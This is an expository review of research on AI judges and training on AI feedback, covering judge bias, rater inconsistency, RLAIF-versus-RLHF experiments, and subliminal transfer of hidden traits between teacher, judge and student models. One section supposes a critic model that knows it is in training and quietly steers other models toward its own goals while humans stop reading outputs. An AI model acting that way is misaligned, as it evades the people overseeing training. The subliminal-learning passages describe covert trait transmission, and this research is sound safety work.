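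People have this bias too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for longer answers and for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in human preference data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human ratings inherit the biases in those ratings. Testing such a judge against more labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal those biases.

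Self-preference is the tendency of models to overrate their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues measured it by checking whether a judge passed more of its own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers, and failed fewer of its own correct ones. On average, the judges did pass more of their own wrong answers, whatever kind of reference they had. The difference was particularly large when they had no reference or used their own answer as one, and expert solutions reduced it.

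This measure doesn't distinguish a judge's bias towards its own answers from ignorance of the subject. A model that has learned a false accounting rule will apply it both when answering a question and when marking the answer. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether the judge also accepts the same mistake when another model makes it. Both cause the same harm when a model trains on its own verdicts.

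### How a fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner and colleagues show that even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B also get all of those right, but A gets another 5% of the set right and B another 15%, so A is 85% accurate and B is 95% accurate. If the judge grades the models against its own answers, it marks their correct answers wrong and their wrong answers right on the 20% of questions it gets wrong. It therefore gives A a score of 95% and B a score of 85%, ranking the less accurate model higher.

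The judge marks an answer as correct if it matches its own, so it penalises models for being right on the 20% of questions that it gets wrong. A scores 95% because it disagrees with the judge on only 5% of questions, while B, the better model, scores 85%. The judge would reverse the ranking of any other set of models that are right wherever it is right.

The effect also appears with real models, although they don't improve on one another quite so neatly. When Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the ranking of the ten leading models changed considerably.

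A judge's overall agreement rate doesn't show how much it distorts the scores. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without knowing more about its errors, a developer can trust the ranking only if the two models' true scores differ by more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, so Dorner and colleagues conclude that the judge would need to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time for every model it grades.

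How a judge's errors are distributed can matter more than how many it makes. In another test, Dorner and colleagues used a judge that was only 60% accurate on MMLU but made its errors at random. The errors affected all models alike, so the ranking of the models remained almost perfect.

### How many true labels a judge can save

A developer can use a small set of true labels to correct for a judge's bias when estimating a model's accuracy. Suppose a judge approves 80% of a model's answers to 100,000 questions. Experts mark 500 of these answers and find that 90% are correct, while the judge approved 81% of the same 500. The judge's figure was 9 points too low on the sample, so adding 9 points to its overall figure of 80% gives an estimate of 89%.

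Dorner and colleagues study the general form of this method, which gives the judge's verdicts more or less weight depending on how informative they are. The estimate is right on average, but the correction comes from only 500 answers, so it is uncertain. If the judge's verdicts are strongly correlated with the truth, the correction is more precise, and the developer needs fewer expert labels to reach a given precision. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of true labels needed is

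labels with the judge = (1 − ρ²) × labels without it

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using only these two sets of data can do better for yes-or-no verdicts.

Their main theorem is that ρ² cannot exceed ½ when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the answers of the model it grades. Even with a million free verdicts, a developer then still needs at least half as many true labels as it would without the judge.

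They prove this for yes-or-no verdicts by working through the possible combinations of error rates. A later part of the paper, which covers judges that give probabilities, leads to a shorter proof:

1. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct. If each answer counts as 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, the variance of these values is b(1 − b).
2. Replace every verdict with r, the actual proportion of answers with that verdict that are correct. If the judge's approved answers are correct 95% of the time, for example, r is 0.95 for all of them. The average squared error of r as a prediction is then the average of r(1 − r), which we can call m, and ρ² = 1 − m / [b(1 − b)].
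3. The judge's error rate, measured as the average probability that r gives to the wrong outcome, is 2m. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, 2m is at least 1 − b.
4. Substituting m ≥ (1 − b)/2 into the formula for ρ² gives

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b) ≤ ½

The last step holds because b is at most 1. For yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove separately that the condition in step 3 holds if the judge is correct no more often than the model is.

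To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge's verdicts on its answers are also right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects every wrong answer, but it also rejects an equal number of correct ones. Half of its rejections are therefore mistaken, but the developer needs expert labels to learn that share. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels (ρ²) is 0.44, so a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 true labels needs 556. A judge that approved everything would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

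The saving is even smaller in cases like the ranking of models A and B. If the task is to answer yes-or-no questions, and the model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge can save at most a ninth of the labels. A more accurate judge can save more. One that makes half as many errors as the model, for example, can save up to three quarters of the labels.

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlations for real models and calculated the largest possible savings. On MMLU with yes-or-no verdicts, the saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it was often well below half. When GPT-4 judged answers on MT-Bench, the saving came close to half for some models but never reached it.

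Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the correction then cut the number of true labels needed by slightly over half for a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but by less than half for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge. Earlier studies of the same correction found that it rarely added the equivalent of more than 50% extra true labels, which cuts the number needed by a third.

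The theorem doesn't apply if judging is so much easier than answering that the judge is more accurate than the model. Krumdick and colleagues found that an expert's solution can make judging this easy, and the same solution can be used to mark many models' answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's rates of correct and mistaken approval in the estimate. A developer who already knew those rates from earlier tests could save more labels than the theorem allows, but only if the judge made the same kinds of error on the new model.

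The theorem is about measuring a model's average score, not about whether training on a judge's labels improves the model. But it affects how anyone could confirm that a model had surpassed its judge, because at that point the judge's verdicts can replace at most half of the true labels, and the rest must come from another source.

### When people disagree with themselves

Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem applies equally to crowd workers, whose labels also have limited value if their majority vote is less accurate than the model they are grading. So people may not be able to supply the true labels either.

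It is not clear that people have stable opinions to measure when they make value judgements. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same person had rated very similar material more than once. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The researchers counted ratings that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent.

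By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The pairs in PluriHarms were less alike, so some of that inconsistency may be reasonable. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. This is much higher than the overall 20%, perhaps because a rater with only one or two pairs counts as much as a rater with many.

Among the inconsistent PRISM cases, 44 involved the same prompt and answer. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference but had to enter a number. They consider another 14 to be preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have seen it as balanced one time and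 evasive the other. The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the proportions don't describe human labels in general.

Wording also changed people's ratings. Two PluriHarms prompts ask, in different technical language, how to increase a nuclear reactor's power while suppressing its safety systems. One rater scored the first 100 for harm and the second 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

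Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors did not cancel out over many labels, contrary to the usual argument. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern could come from the rating scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also say it is unknown whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

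Even so, for nearly one prompt in five, whether an AI judge was right about harm would depend on which human raters the developer kept. Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of the raters' inconsistency, since people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. Raters' demographic and psychological traits predicted very little. Consistent raters also disagree sometimes, because one may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another always reads it as "emotionally supportive".

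Ghafouri and colleagues expect human preferences to be fairly stable when one answer is clearly better than another, and they locate the problem mainly in questions about values. An AI judge has no independent standard for answering those questions.

### Does human supervision have an error floor?

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) claims more generally that if a model learns about its task only from human supervision, and that supervision leaves out or distorts something important, the model will keep making errors however large it is and however much data it receives.

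In the formal version, the model should learn a target Y\* but is trained only on a human signal S. As the data grow, training produces a model that fits S best. By the theorem, if every such model is worse than the best possible model of Y\* by at least some positive amount γ, the trained model's excess error never settles below γ.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The more important question is when the best fit to human labels differs from the truth, which depends on the kind of error people make.

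Suppose each rater chooses the better of two answers 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of five raters is right 94% of the time, and adding more raters brings this close to 100%. A model trained on many such labels can similarly average out the mistakes, so it may become more accurate than any of the raters. With enough data, this kind of noise doesn't create a floor, though Rodriguez Dominguez lists random noise among the floor's sources.

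Suppose that on certain questions, 60% of people prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. A majority vote of five people is right only 32% of the time, and a majority vote of hundreds is almost always wrong. If 10% of questions are like this and the model fits the majority's preferences perfectly, it will choose the wrong answer on that 10%, no matter how many more labels are collected from the same population.

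Rodriguez Dominguez also derives a floor from the data processing inequality, assuming that human supervision is the only source of information about the target. He concludes that labels from another model can reduce noise but add no fundamentally new information, which can come from other sources, for example from running a program or looking something up.

This argument applies to everything people supply, including the text a judge learned from during pretraining. It still allows a judge to make new deductions and to be more accurate than the crowd workers it replaces, because the judge may have learned from better sources. The limit on accuracy is firmest for contingent facts that nobody has recorded and for errors that run through the whole human record.

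Rodriguez Dominguez's experiments do little to establish how high the floor is. In the main test on human preferences, small reward models trained only on human labels chose the preferred answer in 40% to 44% of held-out pairs. Adding a score from a small language model raised this to between 44% and 47%. All of these results are worse than chance, so we can learn little from them about the limits of a working system.

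A test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave a clearer result. The task was to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. The score representing human supervision was accurate 69.6% of the time. It was then combined, with equal weight, with an outside signal based on whether the final answer matched the known correct answer. This raised accuracy to 98.3%. The outside signal alone was always right, but it couldn't have been wrong because it relied on the known answers. The 69.6% is the accuracy of one scoring method, and people checking the same solutions might have done much better.

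To measure the floor directly, researchers would need a large set of questions with known correct answers, and they would need to know how most people would judge candidate answers without seeing the correct ones. Krumdick and colleagues collected similar data for finance, but their experts could see the solutions.

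## Does training on AI labels match training on human labels?

An AI judge that makes more mistakes than people do could still train an equally good model, because training on many thousands of labels averages out unrelated mistakes. The direct test is to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with human labels and one with AI labels, and compare what they write. In the best-known experiments, the two copies did about equally well. But these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are now several generations old. In many of them, the judge was also a better model than the one being trained, which could explain much of the gain from training on AI labels.

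### Three tasks with PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts, to give helpful answers in conversation, and to give harmless ones. The AI labels came from the much larger PaLM 2 Large, and the human labels came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published. Human raters then compared answers from the trained models and from a baseline that had not been through reinforcement learning.

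| How often raters preferred the first model | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over the baseline | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF over the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with an Extra-Small judge over the baseline | 68% | not tested |
| Direct RLAIF with an Extra-Small judge over the baseline | 74% | 66% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant, although a small real difference could have gone undetected. Both methods produced longer answers than the baseline, which may have swayed the raters, but they still beat it after a correction for length. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method gave a meaningful improvement after this correction.

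RLHF and RLAIF summaries can score equally well but have different faults. Some RLHF summaries included plausible details that were not in the post, such as the writer's age, while some RLAIF summaries contained run-on sentences. Lee and colleagues had raters check 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and again found no significant difference between the two methods.

Training on AI labels did clearly better on harmlessness. Raters considered 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline. But this measure doesn't penalise a model for dodging the question, which was the fault Constitutional AI was meant to correct.

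### A judge of the same size

In the main experiment, the small model might have improved because its labels came from a much larger one. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summarisation test with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge. Raters preferred the resulting model to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the large judge, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

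The result is surprising because the small judge was much worse at predicting human preferences. It agreed with the human labels on 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78% for the large judge and 50% expected from guessing. Label quality still seems to matter somewhat. When the researchers trained two models that differed only in how well their AI labels matched human ones, raters significantly preferred the model whose labels matched better. The researchers caution that one such comparison is limited evidence.

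Lee and colleagues do not call the same-size test strict self-improvement, because the two models had been trained differently. The judge had learned to follow many kinds of instruction, whereas the model in training had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Some of the gain could have come from what the judge learned in its instruction training.

They reserve the term for their test on helpful answers, which used direct RLAIF. The judge and the model being trained started with identical weights, and the judge's stayed fixed while it scored the other model's answers. Raters preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time, so it improved without a stronger model to learn from.

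Sharpening would explain this result, since training could have led the model to give more of the answers it already rated highly. The raters judged helpfulness, so their preference doesn't show that the model learned any new facts.

### When the critic is better than the teacher

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a common practice among developers of open models, who would fine-tune a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, the teacher, and then run RLAIF with the stronger GPT-4 as the judge, or critic. Any improvement in the second stage might simply be due to the introduction of GPT-4.

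To test this, the researchers trained several open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on the same prompts. In the usual method, a model first learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 chose between GPT-3.5's answer and the model's own, and the model trained on these preferences with DPO. In the alternative, the researchers fine-tuned the model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference training.

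RLAIF typically improved a model's win rate by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers. But models fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 was both the teacher, which writes the answers, and the critic, which labels the preferences, preference training added little or nothing. The pattern was similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gains from RLAIF were "virtually entirely" due to the critic being stronger than the teacher.

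GPT-4 was both critic and evaluator, using the same judging prompt, which should have favoured RLAIF. But it may also have favoured models that had learned to write like GPT-4, and no human raters checked the results, so the advantage of imitation over RLAIF is less certain. This matters less for the finding that preference training added little when GPT-4 was also the teacher, because both models in that comparison had learned to imitate GPT-4.

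Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a simulation of 100 answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even after training on 500,000 preference labels based on the true ranking, the student performs well below a copy of itself trained to imitate the teacher. The student produces too few good answers for the labels to reinforce. The same coverage problem limits closed loops. RLAIF could outperform imitation if the student sometimes produced better answers than the teacher.

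In another experiment, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B were trained on preferences about each other's answers. Mistral's win rate fell only from 71.1% to 68.5%, and Llama's rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%. Performance therefore depended more on which model was trained than on which model wrote the answers.

These results weaken the case for bootstrapping, in which a model improves without help from a better one. If GPT-4's labels improve a smaller model, the smaller model may only be acquiring some of GPT-4's ability. A developer training its best model has no stronger model to use as a judge. Most reported gains from RLAIF with a strong judge, including the main PaLM 2 results, are therefore poor evidence that a model could improve using its own labels.

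The strict self-improvement test is better evidence because it used no stronger model. Sharma and colleagues' results don't contradict it, because their study tested whether GPT-4's preferences added anything to GPT-4's example answers, while Lee and colleagues tested whether a model could benefit from scoring its own answers.

Sharma and colleagues also warn against concluding that human preference labels are unnecessary. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so their preferences can steer a model towards better answers than they would write themselves. For a language model, however, comparing two long answers can require more computation than writing one. A developer with access to a stronger model may do better to train on its answers than on its preferences.

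### A very small labeller

Tao and Li (2024) report in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* that a weak judge need not do much worse than people. This counts against the idea that most of the gain comes from a strong judge. They used labels from OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, to train models with up to 13 billion. This is an attempt at weak-to-strong generalisation, where a stronger model outperforms the weaker one that supervises it.

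The AI labeller first trained on human preferences from part of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. For each new pair of answers, it chose the one whose probability had risen more during that training. The method therefore reduced the need for human labels but did not remove it. It worked about as well as human labels even when people had labelled only a sixteenth of the data, roughly 6,000 of 100,000 pairs.

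Tao and Li then trained each larger model twice on the remaining pairs, once with the small model's labels and once with the original human ones. A separate reward model gave the two versions similar scores, and sometimes scored the one trained on AI labels higher. When GPT-4 compared their answers to 100 prompts, each version won about half the time. Replacing OPT-125M with a model of 1.3 billion or 8 billion parameters made little difference.

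It's doubtful whether this evaluation could have detected a difference. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a model whose responses GPT-4 would prefer 57% of the time could easily appear equal to the other. The researchers also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on selected labels, and that experiment raises a more serious problem.

| AI labels used for training | Agreement with human labels | Gain in reward score |
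|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6% | 2.61 |
| Only those that matched the human labels | 100% | 2.56 |
| Only those that contradicted the human labels | 0% | 1.79 |

Training on labels that contradicted people every time still produced more than two thirds of the gain. One likely reason is that Tao and Li measured the gain against a pretrained model with no fine-tuning, and their method first fine-tuned that model on the answers the labels favoured. Either answer in a pair could teach such a model to reply like an assistant, so much of the gain may have had nothing to do with choosing the better answer. Labels that always agreed with people did no better than labels that agreed 60.6% of the time, although the set that always agreed was also smaller.

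Tao and Li argue that most of the labeller's disagreements with people were over answers that were about equally good. When they asked GPT-4 to judge each pair ten times, its more frequent choice received 84% of the votes where the labeller and people had agreed, and 66% where they had disagreed. The separate reward model's choice matched the labeller's in 44% of the disputed cases.

This suggests that many of the human labels were close to arbitrary, as Ghafouri and colleagues found for some value judgements. If so, a small model may adequately replace crowd workers on this dataset, but that is weak evidence about tasks with a clearly right answer that the labeller is likely to miss.

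### Sending hard cases to people

Developers can also combine human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues tried this and found no improvement over human labels alone, although they thought other ways of combining them might work. Later methods are designed to use human labels where they matter most.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have a language model label every pair. They fit a reward model to these labels and calculate how much higher it scores the labelled winner than the loser in each pair. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern. A small or negative gap suggests a hard case or a mistake.

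People label pairs from the lower part of this ranking, where mistakes should be common. The procedure reverses the AI label for pairs with the most negative gaps. The next reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels that appear reliable, and the cycle repeats.

Xu and colleagues report that their labels for Anthropic's conversations and the Reddit summaries were about as accurate as a fully human-labelled set and took only 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting datasets outperformed models trained entirely on human labels. The researchers attribute this to careful selection of the data.

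This approach should work best when the judge's mistakes look unusual. But if the judge consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn to reward length, and the biased labels will have large positive gaps, so people will rarely see them. The researchers have people check a sample of these apparently safe labels, but it contains less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 labels, which would reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a mild bias.

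### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Another approach is to measure the judge's bias on pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this correction into DPO. The training loss L measures how poorly the model fits a set of preference labels. Their corrected version is

L_corrected = L(AI labels, all AI-labelled pairs) − [L(AI labels, shared pairs) − L(human labels, shared pairs)]

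The part in brackets estimates how much using the judge's labels instead of people's changes the loss. If the shared pairs contain different kinds of answer from the rest, the method weights the shared pairs to compensate. Dorner and colleagues studied a similar correction for measuring a model's accuracy, but here the correction changes what the model learns.

Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. The part of this limit that depends on the human labels is proportional to

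√(ν / n)

where ν is how often the judge disagrees with people and n is the number of human labels. A judge that disagrees on 10% of pairs therefore needs a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40%, for the same value of this term.

The experiments compared this method with ordinary DPO on an uncorrected mixture of human and AI labels. The table gives each model's win rate against reference answers, as judged by another model.

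| Task | Before preference training | Uncorrected mixture | Corrected | All labels from people or their stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, simulated judge | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Conversation, simulated judge | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Conversation, small model as judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the first two tests, the researchers made the "AI" labels by reversing a random 40% of the human labels. They then restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. Random reversals are noise rather than bias, so these tests don't show how well the method handles a judge that consistently favours long or familiar-sounding answers.

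The third test used real AI labels from a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model took the place of people and also judged the results. The correction recovered much of what the larger model's labels would have taught, but this doesn't show that it would recover human preferences. A second method in the same work did less well with two real models. It raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, compared with 84.3% when all the labels came from the stronger model.

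The reported comparisons also leave out a model trained only on the human-labelled 20%, so we can't tell how much the corrected AI labels added. Liu and colleagues note that many systems still use some human supervision to keep quality from drifting. A comparison with a model trained only on the human labels would help developers decide how much supervision they need.

### Comparisons still to make

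These experiments mostly measured which outputs people, reward models or other language models preferred, and such preferences may not show when a model is more accurate than its raters. None of the experiments trained matching models, one on human labels and one on AI labels, on questions that people often get wrong and then scored both against independently known answers.

The main comparisons between human and AI labels also used equal numbers of each. AI labels are much cheaper, so a comparison at equal cost would include more of them and might favour AI. But if the AI's errors were systematic, the extra labels would mostly repeat them. The human labels came largely from crowd workers, and hiring experts would change both the cost and the quality.

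None of the experiments followed several generations in which each trained model labelled data for the next. A fuller test would start with a current model and train separate copies on labels from crowd workers, experts, a stronger model and the model itself. It would then repeat the process for several rounds and test every copy on questions with checked answers. If the self-labelled copy improved as much as the one trained on the stronger model's labels, transfer from a better model could not explain the self-labelled copy's improvement.

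## Do a supervising model's faults pass to the models it trains?

A model trained by a judge that favours flattering answers will tend to flatter, because flattery earns more reward. A model can also pick up a trait from its teacher or judge through data unrelated to that trait. Both effects could compound if each new model supervises the next, but there is less evidence for this, and it comes mostly from small models.

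### Why bias is worse than noise

A judge's random errors nearly cancel over many labels, as human raters' independent mistakes do, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose the judge's random errors are typically about one point up or down, and it also gives every flattering answer an extra 0.1 points. On a single answer, the random error is typically about ten times the bonus. Over 10,000 flattering answers, the random errors average only about 1/√10,000, or 0.01 points, while the average bonus is still 0.1.

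Repeated training widens the gap between the effects of a consistent bias and those of random errors. Under Ferbach and colleagues' selection formula, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^0.1. If 20% of answers flatter at the start, about 40% do after ten rounds and 83% after thirty. Random errors differ from round to round, so their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

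Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, describe a very noisy judge that was still useful. It checked answers against lists of written requirements, such as a limit of 200 words, and an answer got a reward only if it met all of them. They had the judge score 1,000 answers 16 times each, and its verdicts on every requirement stayed the same across all 16 scorings for only 24% of the answers. A model trained with this judge improved even on tasks unlike those in its training. One reason is that many of the changes in the judge's verdicts didn't affect the reward. For example, an answer that fails on length in one scoring and on format in the next gets no reward either time.

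The same researchers had more trouble with a consistent error. They trained a judge to recognise correct solutions, but all the correct examples came from Gemini, which writes at length, and all the incorrect ones from MiMo, a terser model. The judge learned to rely on length and style. Its training reward kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced test set had stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics. Balancing the sources fixed the problem. Li and colleagues argue that models tend to learn whichever pattern in the labels is easiest, whether or not anyone intended it.

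### The early argument about amplification

When Anthropic, DeepMind and Google Brain began training language models on their own output, an early objection was that this could amplify the models' existing faults. A judge that shares a model's fault won't penalize it, so the fault would become more common with each round. Researchers who train classifiers on automatically generated labels had long known of this risk, because unseen errors grow the same way in self-training.

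In a more alarming version, the model has long-term goals of its own and knows it is in training. As a critic, it could favour answers that push another model towards the same goals, and people who no longer read the answers would have fewer chances to notice. The suggested remedy was to let models point out flaws but leave the final judgement to a person. The objection came with a concession that AI feedback had so far done more good than harm in experiments.

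### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a way for traits to spread that filtering the data does not stop. They called it subliminal learning. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random-looking numbers.
2. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
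3. A student, which starts from the same base model as the teacher, trains on these numbers without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Students often name their teacher's favourite animal, but how often can depend on how they are trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) replicated the effect by training students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. A student trained with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, named the cat only 3% of the time. Another, trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), named it 87% of the time. LoRA freezes the weights and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how many directions it can take, and here the rank was one, the lowest possible.

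Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from similar results that the effect depends on LoRA. They found it only at intermediate ranks, and it usually faded when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. One student trained with the default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with that prompt and in 13% when tested without a system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

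Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about rank. Once they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted the preference best. Full fine-tuning could transmit it too, but needed far more data. Calling the effect an artefact therefore seems too strong, although it is fragile. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the ordinary method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1.

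Other replications extend the effect and suggest limits to it. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a student trained on a biased teacher's numerical labels for an unrelated task also began to write more like that teacher. Compared with a control student's, its wording was closer to the teacher's on 168 examples, further on 71 and equally close on 95. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), random numbers and gibberish passed on a preference better than medical text, so ordinary training data may transmit less than these experiments suggest.

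Cloud and colleagues held that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. One proposed explanation is that a model's internal representations link apparently unrelated tokens, so a change that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Training on those numbers then makes "owl" more likely. A different base model would have different links, so training it on the same numbers would do little to make "owl" more likely.

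Developers limit the loss of variety when a judge selects answers by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. These penalties may also make it easier for faults to pass to the trained model. Feng and colleagues found that penalising changes to the weights strengthened subliminal learning. A stronger DPO penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect in a related experiment, where the trait passed through pairs selected from an existing preference dataset.

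### Traits in a judge's scores

In RLAIF, the judge only ranks or scores the student's own answers, so the student never copies text the judge wrote. This seems to leave little room for the judge to pass on hidden traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether one preference label per pair of answers was enough to transmit them.

A neutral model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model served as the judge and gave each sequence the score

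Δs = log p(sequence | "You love cats…") − log p(sequence | neutral instruction)

The highest-scoring sequence became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, then asked both about their favourite animal. The first student gave the judge's favourite a higher probability than the second did on 82% of the questions for cats and 96% for lions. For pandas the figure was 52%, about chance.

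The researchers then repeated the process with the trained students' own output. The gap between the two students grew by 42% to 65%, depending on the animal, with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred sequences, but shrank by 28% to 87% with DPO. It is therefore unclear from this one further round whether repeating the process amplifies the gap.

The scores also came from comparing the judge's internal probabilities with those of a neutral judge. Usually, a judge chooses between two sequences by naming one. With that method, a judge instructed to love an animal did not pass the preference on, while a judge that had acquired its preference through training passed it on for lions but not for cats.

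In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the comparison with a neutral judge and used a standard form of reinforcement learning. Student models with one to two billion parameters wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge built on the same base model scored this text by the probability it assigned to it. The researchers compared pairs of training runs whose judges preferred different animals, to isolate the effect of that preference.

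They found a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, animals and method. The shifts were small. A fairly typical one changed the relative odds of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animal that students named seemed to change in only two combinations. The shift disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the reward on which the two judges differed.

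For lists of numbers, the preference passed to the student through the numbers' size, because mentioning a particular animal made the judge favour larger or smaller numbers. Judges told to hate the animal mostly favoured the same numbers as judges told to love it, so much of what the student received came from the mention of the animal rather than the judge's attitude to it.

Kim and Choi also tested judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six of the 12 combinations showed a reliable shift, but in two of them the student moved away from the judge's preference. Some of the rudeness and harshness carried over into the students' answers.

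No transfer was detectable when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model from the student's own family. The risk remains in a closed loop, where the judge and the student share a base model by definition. A developer could weaken this hidden transfer by using an unrelated judge, but a judge's open preference for flattery would still reach the student through the labels.

Mixing sources can reduce ordinary errors too. Vu and colleagues prove that when linear models train partly on one another's output, an error caused by a gap in one model's starting data can, under certain conditions, shrink to zero over the generations.

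### A judge trained on its own verdicts

The judge stayed the same in the experiments with animals, but Li and colleagues briefly describe one that changed. It had to infer a user's unstated requirements from a conversation, then decide whether an answer met them. The researchers trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts and had it judge the same set of answers each time. It accepted fewer after every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although its individual criticisms still looked plausible.

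This is an anecdote from ongoing work, and Li and colleagues do not give acceptance rates or the number of rounds they ran. They argue that the data processing inequality predicts this result for a closed loop, but the theorem implies only that the judge cannot gain information about the task. It does not explain why the judge became stricter instead of more lenient. The judges that Song and colleagues tested were lenient, so a different judge might well become more lenient over time.

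The drift was visible because the answers stayed the same. If the model producing them had also been changing, a falling acceptance rate might have looked like a sign of worse answers.

### Fixed words and frozen judges

Li and colleagues recommend keeping the reference fixed, whether it is a set of principles, a frozen judge or a separate model that evaluates the output. Let X be the task, Z_t the model after t rounds and S the outside signal. The information I that the next model can have about the task is then limited by

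I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

The last term is the information about the task that the model can still get from the signal. If the reference is a frozen copy of the original model, it can restore information that later models have lost, but it cannot add any that the original lacked.

Freezing a judge also preserves its faults. In the flattery example, the judge's bonus never changed, yet flattering answers rose from 20% to 83%. Like a reward model, a frozen judge may become less reliable as the student's answers change. Developers then have to choose between keeping an outdated judge and switching to a new one that may apply a different standard.

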